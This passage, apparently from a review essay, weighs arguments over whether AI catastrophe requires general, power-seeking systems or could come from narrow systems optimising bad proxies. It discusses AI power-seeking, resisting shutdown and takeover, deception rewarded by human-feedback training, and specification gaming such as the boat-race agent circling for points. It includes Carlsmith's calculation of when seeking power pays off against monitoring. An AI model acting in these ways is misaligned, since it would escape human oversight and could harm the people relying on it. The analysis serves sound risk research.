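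He focused on that brief period because he thought it was the last time people could still change the outcome, and because he wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate whatever one believed about the singularity. Shulman doubted that society could stay in such a halfway state for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo problems such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

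Part I of Christiano's post is a fair source for the claim that people could lose control without any system setting out to take it, but a poor source for the claim that narrow systems would be enough. In his account, the decline is complete only when human reasoning can no longer compete with machine reasoning about how to run a society, and a machine that reasons about that better than people do is hardly narrow. Christiano also expected the dangerous period to come just before progress became explosive.

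The commenter Donald Hobson considered what would happen if AI stopped well short of that point, at systems a little better than those of 2019 that learn by trial and error and that people trust enough to put in charge of things. One controls a city's traffic lights and learns to send drivers round in circles, because moving cars do not count as part of a jam. Another reduces recorded crime by making the report form longer. Hobson thought people would quickly notice such failures, and that each one would make them slower to trust the next system. He did not expect the result to be significantly more powerful, or less aligned, than modern capitalism.

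Hobson's argument is strongest where failures are visible. Drivers notice when they are going in circles, but the hospitals that ranked patients by cost did not notice the bias until outside researchers found it. Narrow systems can therefore do more hidden damage than Hobson allowed. Such damage is still different from loss of control, however, and Hobson expected people to stay in charge mainly because they would still have the best abstract reasoning and the power to switch the systems off.

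### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route to permanent harm. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk *decisive* if the catastrophe would be abrupt and large-scale. The usual example is a *superintelligence*, an AI that surpasses human abilities, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the world's resources into them. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

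She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate permanently. A fault in one system can also trigger failures in others that depend on it, and those failures can make the original fault worse. Once enough parts of society are fragile, a shock that they would previously have absorbed may cause much of society to collapse.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

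Kasirzadeh writes in a footnote that her core argument holds for general AI and superintelligence, and also for narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains. The argument therefore does not depend on general intelligence. But most credit-scoring software is not "extreme" or "uncontrollable", and the AI in her scenario has taken over its own maintenance and even creative work. Proxies also play a fairly small part in the scenario. The attack on the power grids and much of the surveillance are deliberate, not side effects of optimizing a proxy.

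She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections can also carry help and countries resumed trade and travel afterwards.

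In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that narrow systems could act as an existential *risk factor*, an idea they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one. A war between great powers is a common example, since it might push countries towards using nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen try to trace indirect pathways from narrow AI to existential risk without assuming general intelligence, and they concentrate on systems that already exist or have a clear path to deployment.

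One of their pathways begins with social media companies optimising proxies such as time spent and engagement, which tends to promote emotionally charged material. This increases polarisation and the spread of false information. Politicians then find it harder to compromise, and citizens become less willing to follow public health advice, so the next serious pandemic does more damage. Other pathways have little to do with proxies, such as AI surveillance that helps a repressive government stay in power, or an arms race between states that ends in nuclear war.

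Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a pandemic destroying civilisation this century is 1 in 1,000, and that engagement ranking raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. Ranking would then account for a sixth of the total risk, even though the direct cause of death would be a virus. Whether proxy failure "caused" the catastrophe depends partly on how one counts contributing causes.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not try to estimate them. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. Better vaccine research might reduce pandemic risk by more than polarisation increases it, so their pathways cannot show that narrow AI makes existential catastrophe more likely overall. One pathway does depend on general intelligence, because competition over today's AI may lead developers to neglect safety when they later build a general system.

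### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They attribute how well economies, states and cultures serve people to two things: people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and institutions need human labour and thought to function. They think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

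In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay wages because they need people's work, and those wages give companies a reason to supply what people want. If AI did the work instead, most of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A government that used wages as its warning sign would therefore see them rising until quite late.

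States depend on people for taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from its citizens' work and neglects the schools until that work produces a tenth less. The government then loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies provided 90% of the revenue and citizens 10%, the same neglect would reduce revenue by 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and can give less attention to their citizens.

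Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves can survive even if it ruins those communities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from economic harm can move the problem from the economy to the state. If people lose their jobs and the state supports them with money from AI companies, they become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible for whoever makes it, and people can keep losing control even if no AI system seeks power and every system follows its instructions.

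Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow existing incentives more effectively, including those that already reward outcomes that are bad for people. This is very close to Part I of Christiano's post. Their argument also involves a more fundamental proxy problem, although they do not put it in these terms. Economic growth has been a tolerable proxy for human welfare partly because it required healthy, educated workers with money to spend. If growth stops requiring such workers, the figures can keep rising while people get less and less of the benefit. Goodhart's equation for the demand for money failed similarly when a reform changed the banking arrangements it depended on.

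Their proposals have the same weakness. They suggest monitoring human influence with measures such as labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, which would indicate how well people can understand the law. These might work well as warnings, but if legislators had to meet a target for simplicity, they could pass short laws and leave the complicated parts to an automated agency.

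Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that no sudden jump in capability is necessary, but they assume that AI will eventually compete with or outperform people across nearly all cognitive domains, and that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role in society. An AI with these abilities would count as generally intelligent on any ordinary definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the scenario in the same way, and its diagram of the pathway begins with "AIs with general capabilities".

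The argument also assumes that AI can replace people in most tasks. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into other work. As long as institutions need people for a large share of tasks, people keep some of their bargaining power. Many specialised systems might in principle cover every task without any general system. But somebody would still have to coordinate them and handle situations none of them was built for, which is the kind of work that has kept people necessary so far.

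### Replies to the gradual account

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow the process. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank is failing. Expectations about AI could therefore provoke mass movements and political conflict long before the technology can do what people fear.

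This is a good criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and who argue that economic pressure could defeat them. Christiano also expected populist demands for reform, though he thought they would be badly directed. The main disagreement is about who would win. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but he does not show that people would keep their influence, and he thinks the conflict itself might do the most serious damage.

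Other replies concern whether the loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not establish either condition. A hospital may be unable to function without its software, but its managers may still be able to choose a different supplier. The gradual account is least developed on the second condition. It explains in detail how influence might shrink but says much less about why nobody could ever restore it.

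*Position* (2026) accepts the comparison with rentier states and urges governments to tax the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process while they still have a reason to care about citizens. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence. A token tax would also make the government rely more on AI for its revenue, and relying on revenue that doesn't come from citizens is what makes a rentier state unresponsive. The money could protect people from poverty, but protecting their influence would take something more, such as a legal entitlement that a later government could not easily withdraw.

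Sympathetic readers have mostly accepted the mechanism. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls its point about culture great, because human societies have only ever tried ideas that kept people productive enough to survive. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* says the problem is major even if humanity survives other dangers from AI, and that no solution proposed so far is good.

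*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could begin before AI can replace anyone outright. People would first compete with teams made up of a person and an AI assistant. If these teams are more efficient, but their work expresses values that their human members would not have expressed on their own, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. This could happen with AI that is much less general than the full scenario requires. However, people who could change course would still be in place, so this describes an early stage of the process and does not show that the later stages would follow.

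Matthew Barnett gave a more radical reply in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, asking whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that people generally do not regret it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as evidence that owning capital does not guarantee lasting power when technology changes quickly. The comparison is less reassuring for people who would be in the aristocrats' position. Aristocrats who lost power still lived in a society run by other human beings, under laws and customs they could understand, whereas in the worst version of the gradual scenario people can no longer afford food.

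### What each account assumes about AI

None of these accounts requires a single system to seize power, but they assume quite different levels of AI capability.

| Account | AI it relies on | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Existing and near-term systems | Narrow systems, with one pathway that leads to general AI |
| Kasirzadeh | Many systems, including advanced agents | Broadly capable systems without power-seeking, though narrow ones with extreme abilities might do |
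| Kulveit and colleagues | AI that rivals people at nearly all cognitive tasks | General AI without power-seeking |
| Christiano, Part I | Very capable AI, shortly before explosive progress | General AI in practice, without power-seeking |

Only Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen build their case mainly on narrow systems, and in most of their pathways something else, such as a war or a virus, directly causes the catastrophe. The two accounts in which proxies and incentives themselves gradually take control away from people both assume AI that can do most of what people do. They therefore support the claim that permanent loss of control does not require power-seeking much better than the claim that it does not require general intelligence.

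## The view that catastrophe requires general, power-seeking AI

People who think that catastrophe requires general, power-seeking AI start from the fact that a simple formula can't resist being replaced. If a hospital replaces its patient-ranking formula, any resistance will come from people, such as managers or the supplier. Proponents therefore expect permanent damage only if the system pursuing a bad proxy can plan across many areas of life and work against anyone who tries to correct it.

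### A goal taken literally

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known account of how a bad proxy could lead to human extinction. He uses the term *perverse instantiation* for an AI achieving its goal in a way that its programmers did not intend. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes an AI with the goal of making people smile, which it could do by making them happy or by acting directly on their facial muscles. Bostrom accepts that an AI this intelligent would presumably know what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be to make people smile, so the knowledge would not change what it did.

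Modest goals may not be safe either. An AI told to make ten paperclips can never be completely certain it has made exactly ten, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*.

A narrow system with the same goal would be far less dangerous. Suppose a program chooses from 10,000 video clips and learns which ones make viewers smile at their webcams. It may learn to show cruel pranks, which would be a proxy failure. But it can only play clips, so it can't touch anybody's face. Better optimisation would only help it find the clips that score highest.

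Bostrom's scenario, as the reading-group guide notes, assumes that people have already built an agent more competent than any before it, and that they don't get a second try. A summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology think tank, adds that the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* over all other intelligences, so even a minor error in its goal can be disastrous. The argument is therefore about a small error in an overwhelmingly powerful system, whereas most of the software that hospitals and benefits agencies use has a large error and very little power of its own.

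### Three conditions for a dangerous system

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes much less than a superintelligence. He considers systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
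- *Strategic awareness* means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

The software that ranks patients by cost has none of these properties. It produces a number for each patient, but it doesn't compare plans or represent the hospital that might replace it. Carlsmith does count AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but it models only the game. He thinks self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness. A narrow system can therefore plan very well and still never seek power, because it can't represent anything that power would help it do.

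Carlsmith says that his conditions do not require general intelligence. A system might far surpass people at hacking and strategy but be poor at many other tasks. It would still need a broad understanding of the world to be strategically aware, so it would not be narrow. His argument requires broad planning and power-seeking, and general intelligence is the most obvious way to get them, but not the only one.

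Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it makes damage much harder to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist cleanup. An AI that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

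This is the best argument for the view, though it leaves out the people who benefit from a bad proxy. An agency that saves money by wrongly refusing claims has reason to keep the software, and its lawyers can defend it in court. But officials can lose elections and lawsuits, so their resistance might keep a bad proxy in use for ten years but is less likely to keep it in use forever.

Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the estimate highly unstable, and he deliberately left out catastrophe by other routes. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay, counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it take over. Narrow systems can't attempt a takeover in this sense, but people might still lose control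 without a takeover attempt.

### When seeking power is worthwhile

Bostrom and Carlsmith both rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A toy example shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind.

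The example treats the agent's goal as a random draw, whereas developers try to train particular goals into their systems, including a willingness to be switched off. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems do not establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the case for catastrophe needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more sympathetic, concluding that the claim of instrumental convergence has at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

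In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that he left the idea too vague in some of his earlier work. An AI may have some incentive to seek power and still have a better option. In simplified form, seeking power is worthwhile only if

pS + (1 − p)F > N

Here p is the chance of success, S and F are the values the AI places on succeeding and failing, and N is the value of the best option that doesn't involve seeking power. If S is 100, F is 0 and N is 90, seeking power is worthwhile for the AI only if p is above 90%. An AI that is fairly satisfied with ordinary work and faces good monitoring would therefore not try. If it could easily take over in many ways, even a slight preference for having power would be enough to make it try.

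Carlsmith thinks older arguments seemed stronger than they were because they assumed an AI that could take over very easily. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligence could be able to take over this easily if AI progress is very fast, but thinks people may well be able to prevent AI from gaining that advantage. On this account, even a general system with bad goals is dangerous only if it has a good enough opportunity to take over.

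### Ngo against the slow catastrophe

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, with Chan and Mindermann, argues that general AI systems could learn to deceive people and to pursue misaligned goals by seeking power, if developers train them as they train today's most capable models. In a separate essay, Ngo asked whether narrow AI that is not an agent could also cause a catastrophe. He read Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a story about narrow systems and examined it step by step.

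Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. Ngo then added a note that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his essay. His objections are still useful against anyone who does believe the narrow version.

Ngo first argued that the burden of proof falls on those who predict harm, because new technologies usually do more good than harm and people tend to restrict the uses that hurt them. Google's search engine, for example, optimises measurable quantities, yet it gives people much better access to information. Christiano did not dispute the benefits, but he worried that people would lose influence relative to machines, even if they became better informed than ever.

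Ngo also doubted that narrow systems could do what the story describes. An AI that hides police failures would have to stop surveys from revealing them and overcome officials' objections. An AI learning extortion might have to wait months to find out whether a method leads to an arrest, so training would be very slow. Both tasks seem to need general reasoning. But Ngo, like Tobias Baumann, thought a general AI should also be easier to train on goals that are hard to measure. If it resisted such training, the problem would be the familiar one of misaligned, power-seeking AI.

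Christiano answered that developers choose systems by trial and error even when the systems understand what they are doing. He suggested that an AI trained on tasks lasting 100 days might also perform well over 10,000 days, for example by acquiring money and influence first and turning to its trained objective later. Learning to plan further ahead would not necessarily teach it to care about things that nobody can measure. Christiano called these wide-open empirical questions. His example partly supports Ngo's point, because an AI that gathers money and influence for later use is seeking power.

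They also disagreed about competition. Ngo saw little pressure on police forces or legislators to optimise anything very hard. Large technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments can punish companies that cause serious harm. Christiano replied that he was not assuming any increase in competition. He expected easily measured goals to become easier to pursue, so organisations with such goals would do better.

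A small difference in growth is enough for this to matter. If two equally large organisations each grow by 3% a year, and AI then raises the growth of the one with the more measurable goal to 6%, that organisation will be about twice as large as the other after 25 years. Ngo objected that a company chasing a poor measure may fail, for example by increasing revenue so recklessly that it goes bankrupt. Christiano replied that long-term profit and survival are also easy to measure. This is a good answer about companies, but a company that wants to survive for decades also has to avoid driving away its customers and provoking regulators.

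Christiano had written that countries which slow down would fall behind their rivals. Ngo thought military advantage would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies, which a country could develop without reorganising its whole society. He also thought governments competing over economic growth would have reason to supervise markets more closely. He doubted that the United States was very concerned about falling behind China, while Christiano thought this ranked quite high among American policymakers' worries.

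Finally, Ngo questioned whether an automated economy would be too complicated to steer. He expected officials to have far more data than they do now, and better tools for analysing it. He also saw no reason why millions of systems with different simple goals should push in the same direction instead of mostly cancelling each other out. Christiano replied that organisations pursuing measurable goals would control a growing share of resources. That would give them the power to resist reforms, but it doesn't explain why they would all resist the same one.

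Ngo also thought that Facebook's news feed weakly steered the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano replied that it did so no more meaningfully than a toaster steers the world towards more toast, though he would have judged it differently if it chose its actions for their long-term effect on polarisation. He agreed informally that "non-agentic" reasoning is not concerning, provided that "agentic" covers everything that steers the future.

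Ngo allowed some exceptions. A narrow system might become very good at manipulating people, because there is plenty of data on how they respond and human psychology changes slowly. He expected AI propaganda to make totalitarian takeovers more likely, and he thought AI-driven addiction could become a large public health problem without being a catastrophe. In the propaganda case, the people using the software are the ones seeking power.

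### Deception without a plan

The researcher John Wentworth thinks power-seeking is an unnecessary assumption. He was commenting on a survey of ideas about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which had identified power-seeking AI that deceives people as the most likely route. Wentworth pointed to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training method in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, the method rewards convincing mistakes, and the AI misleads people without having planned to.

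Another commenter asked why this would lead to anything worse than some deceived users. Wentworth replied that companies will let AI run large parts of the economy because it is profitable, and that the resulting changes will come faster than people can respond. Systems that mislead people in ways that gain power will also tend to make more money, so companies will keep using them. Suppose a tenth of automated fund managers happen to report their results in a way that hides losses. Clients move their savings to the funds that seem to do best, and after some years the misleading managers may hold most of the money, though none of them set out to get it.

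Wentworth considered this more probable than the usual account because it assumes less. One of the survey's authors replied that the account with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone prevent it. He guessed that catastrophes from misaligned AI were 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not, so about 95% would involve it. As long as people can switch an AI off, an AI that never considers deceiving them will ask for their help with its undesirable plans, and they will stop it.

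Wentworth replied that people mostly deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and that AI could acquire similar habits. A search of its internal reasoning for thoughts about deception might then find nothing. The survey author found this plausible but could not see exactly how it would lead to catastrophe.

Wentworth makes a good case that an AI needs no *desire* for power to cause a catastrophe. But his account still depends on power-seeking behaviour, because competition favours systems that gain power whether or not they intend to. His argument is weaker where people eventually discover the deception, since clients who learn about concealed losses can withdraw their money. He also had in mind AI that could run most of the economy, not narrow systems. He thought an AI could probably disempower humanity if it surpassed a very intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses someone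 of well below average intelligence.

### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

Even if narrow systems can't cause a catastrophe, people may not keep them narrow. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) examined how the decline Christiano describes in Part I might become permanent, and two commenters discussed what would happen as the systems became more powerful.

Vanessa Kosoy argued that anyone seeking economic, political or military advantage can gain a great deal by applying long-term planning to open-ended problems. A company with separate programs for pricing, advertising and hiring will do better with one program that plans all three together. Kosoy called the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each actor benefits from deploying a general system in the short term, but in the long term the systems destroy everything people value.

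Donald Hobson expected AI slightly better than that of 2019 to be no more dangerous than modern capitalism, but he thought that most easily measured goals would end in disaster if an AI optimised them hard enough. An AI that aims to reduce crime might begin with education and the removal of lead pollution. With enough power, it could use microscopic machines to rewire people's brains and make them perfectly obedient. Hobson saw no sharp line between these methods, since all of them reduce crime. He later added that he was describing the end state, and that things might go wrong in milder ways for decades first. Together, his comments on weaker and more powerful AI make capability the deciding factor, because the measure can be equally crude in both cases.

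Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that general planners will replace narrower systems. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need them, specialised systems are often more efficient, and fear of the risks may lead developers to choose safer designs. He adds that people have often been wrong when they used how humans do a task to predict which abilities an AI would need for it. Still, he thinks planning and strategic awareness are useful enough that developers will have strong incentives to build them in.

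Modular design offers only limited protection. Carlsmith gives an example in which one program proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on profits, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single program has the goal of increasing the company's profits, but together they do what a chief executive does. A system can therefore plan broadly even if each of its parts is narrow. However, its designers would know they were building a planner, and they could put a person in charge of one of the steps. Rohin Shah, replying to another comment on Clarke's post, expected AI systems to remain modular even in the long run.

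### How good the evidence is

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar (2023) assessed how well research supports each part of the argument. She drew on published work and interviews with six AI researchers, none of whom was sceptical of existential risk. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, told AI Impacts that misaligned power-seeking was her central concern (*Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*). She based roughly 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

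Hadshar found strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which an AI satisfies the literal wording of its objective but not its designers' intent. For example, OpenAI rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing. Most of the clear examples come from toy settings like this. Hadshar also counts the cost-based health software, but that software didn't exploit a loophole. It predicted exactly what its makers had designed it to predict. The case is therefore not evidence that gaming gets worse as systems become more capable, and Hadshar found only tentative experimental support for that possibility.

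She could not establish that specification gaming would become extreme enough to threaten humanity. For that to happen, the faulty objective would have to look good enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then diverge drastically from what they wanted. None of the examples she found was catastrophic. The theoretical case for power-seeking seemed fairly strong to her, but she knew of no convincing real-world example. Language models had produced text expressing a wish for power, but they might have been imitating their training data. Overall, she judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

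Hadshar suggested that the systems of 2023 might not have been goal-directed enough to show power-seeking even if the theory was right. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions concerning agency and motivation, although he was less sure that seeking power would be worthwhile for them. If he is right, the behavior of newer agents is a much better test of the theory than anything Hadshar could examine. But agents that plan across many kinds of task are not narrow, so even an alarming result from one would not show that a narrow system could do comparable damage.

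## The view that people notice bad proxies and replace them

People who hold this view accept that bad proxies are common and sometimes do serious harm. They regard proxy failure as an ordinary problem of running large organisations, like waste or fraud, which people limit by noticing mistakes and changing the rules. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a forum post co-written by Tom Davidson, mentions a historical argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and optimised them harder, yet life has kept getting better. The proxies may still have done damage that better technology outweighed, but the record is evidence against the idea that optimising more proxies must make life worse on the whole.

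### A diet of vinegar

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig, who worked for the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems whose objective and limits are all weighted sums, such as finding the cheapest mix of goods that meets a set of requirements. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (Grue_Slinky, 2019) describes how Dantzig later applied it to his own meals. He wanted to lose weight without going hungry, so he had the program look for the bulkiest diet within a calorie limit. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer chose, starting with supper that evening.

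The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky thinks people usually try a powerful new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. People went on valuing love and justice after computers arrived, though somebody in 1950 might have worried that computers would make them forget about both, since nobody can reduce either to arithmetic. Anyone who expects machine learning to be different therefore has to explain why. Grue_Slinky accepts general intelligence as a good reason, but doubts that more specialised AI provides one.

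Dantzig's mistake was unusually easy to correct. The answer was obviously absurd, Dantzig could change the program himself, and he had a reason to do so before he started the diet because he was the one who would have to eat it. The optimistic view requires similar conditions to hold for harmful proxies in general. People must be able to see the error, somebody with the power to correct it must have a reason to do so, and the correction must come before the damage is irreversible. The last requirement is much harder to meet for individuals than for societies. A family that loses its home in the first year of a faulty benefits formula may never recover, even if the country replaces the formula after five years.

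Bad proxies are also not always as obvious as Dantzig's story suggests. If the computer had recommended a sensible-looking diet that lacked one vitamin, he might have eaten it for months before falling ill. The mistake in the hospital software that ranked patients by cost was similarly hard to notice, because the rankings looked reasonable to the people using them.

One commenter replied that early programs only gave advice, so trying them out was almost free of risk. The systems in Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* act with some independence and could do unexpected things before anyone noticed. Another commenter thought Part I applied only if AI was responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no real precedent. This reading answers the historical objection but makes Part I much harder to test in advance.

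Grue_Slinky's second objection was that the decline should appear gradually, well before general AI, but that there was no particular sign of it at the end of the 2010s. The commenter who had given the 90% figure replied that AI still had very little economic effect, and that biased algorithms were an early sign because nobody can measure fairness. The hospital case only partly supports this reply, because researchers measured the disparity, and changing the prediction target removed most of it. Another commenter cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who believes social media algorithms already show the problem.

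The third objection was that Christiano had no good reason to single out measurability. Machine learning also struggles with cause and effect, and with subjects that have little data. Records of a country's yearly GDP supply a few hundred data points at most, so AI might advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. Grue_Slinky suspected that one could invent a failure story for each weakness. The reply was that deep learning would probably overcome all of these weaknesses, but that getting AI to do what people mean, not just what they measure, was the most likely to fail.

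A wrong target is harder to notice than a model's other weaknesses, because the model can get excellent results on its own tests while it does harm. A model that lacks data, for example, will usually perform badly on its tests, so its users know something is wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give organisations a larger role in correcting mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from *diffusion*, in which people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. Harm and benefit come mostly from use, so slow diffusion gives people time to find mistakes even if the methods improve very fast.

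Their evidence includes about 50 kinds of system that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, collected for *Against Predictive Optimization*. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave everywhere people use it. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a car company can't let its software learn from millions of crashes.

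Radiology has changed slowly, as they describe. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when he said it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong. They regard misalignment as an important problem for developers to address before and after release. But an AI would have to perform well on less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those earlier tests. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks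 they discuss.

Testing of this kind would probably have stopped a program that prescribed vinegar, but not necessarily the hospital software, which did exactly what its makers asked. If testers check a system against the proxy it optimises, one that optimises it better will pass more easily. Slow diffusion does not protect against simple formulas, because organisations adopted many of them long ago. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

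The AI Futures Project objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by their hospitals, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that wide use can be shallow. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The doctors' use of ChatGPT is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control, because a hospital can audit a tool it bought much more easily than a chatbot its staff consult on their phones.

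The main disagreement is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, making arguments about slow adoption irrelevant. If so, the optimistic view fails for very capable AI, but this gives no reason to doubt it for narrow systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also focuses on superintelligent AI. It accepts that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical fields but rejects the claim that people will keep control.

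In a later companion guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged when the language model GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis does not depend on one model's performance. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed with them about its slow effect on jobs but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action.

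Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against misuse they rely on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, for example, defenders improved their software and paid people to report weaknesses. But the transition was painful, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, because too many people can block a decision. Their answer concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, not proxies, but a government that is slow to fix known weaknesses in its computers may be just as slow to fix a known fault in a benefits formula.

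### Hiring someone more capable

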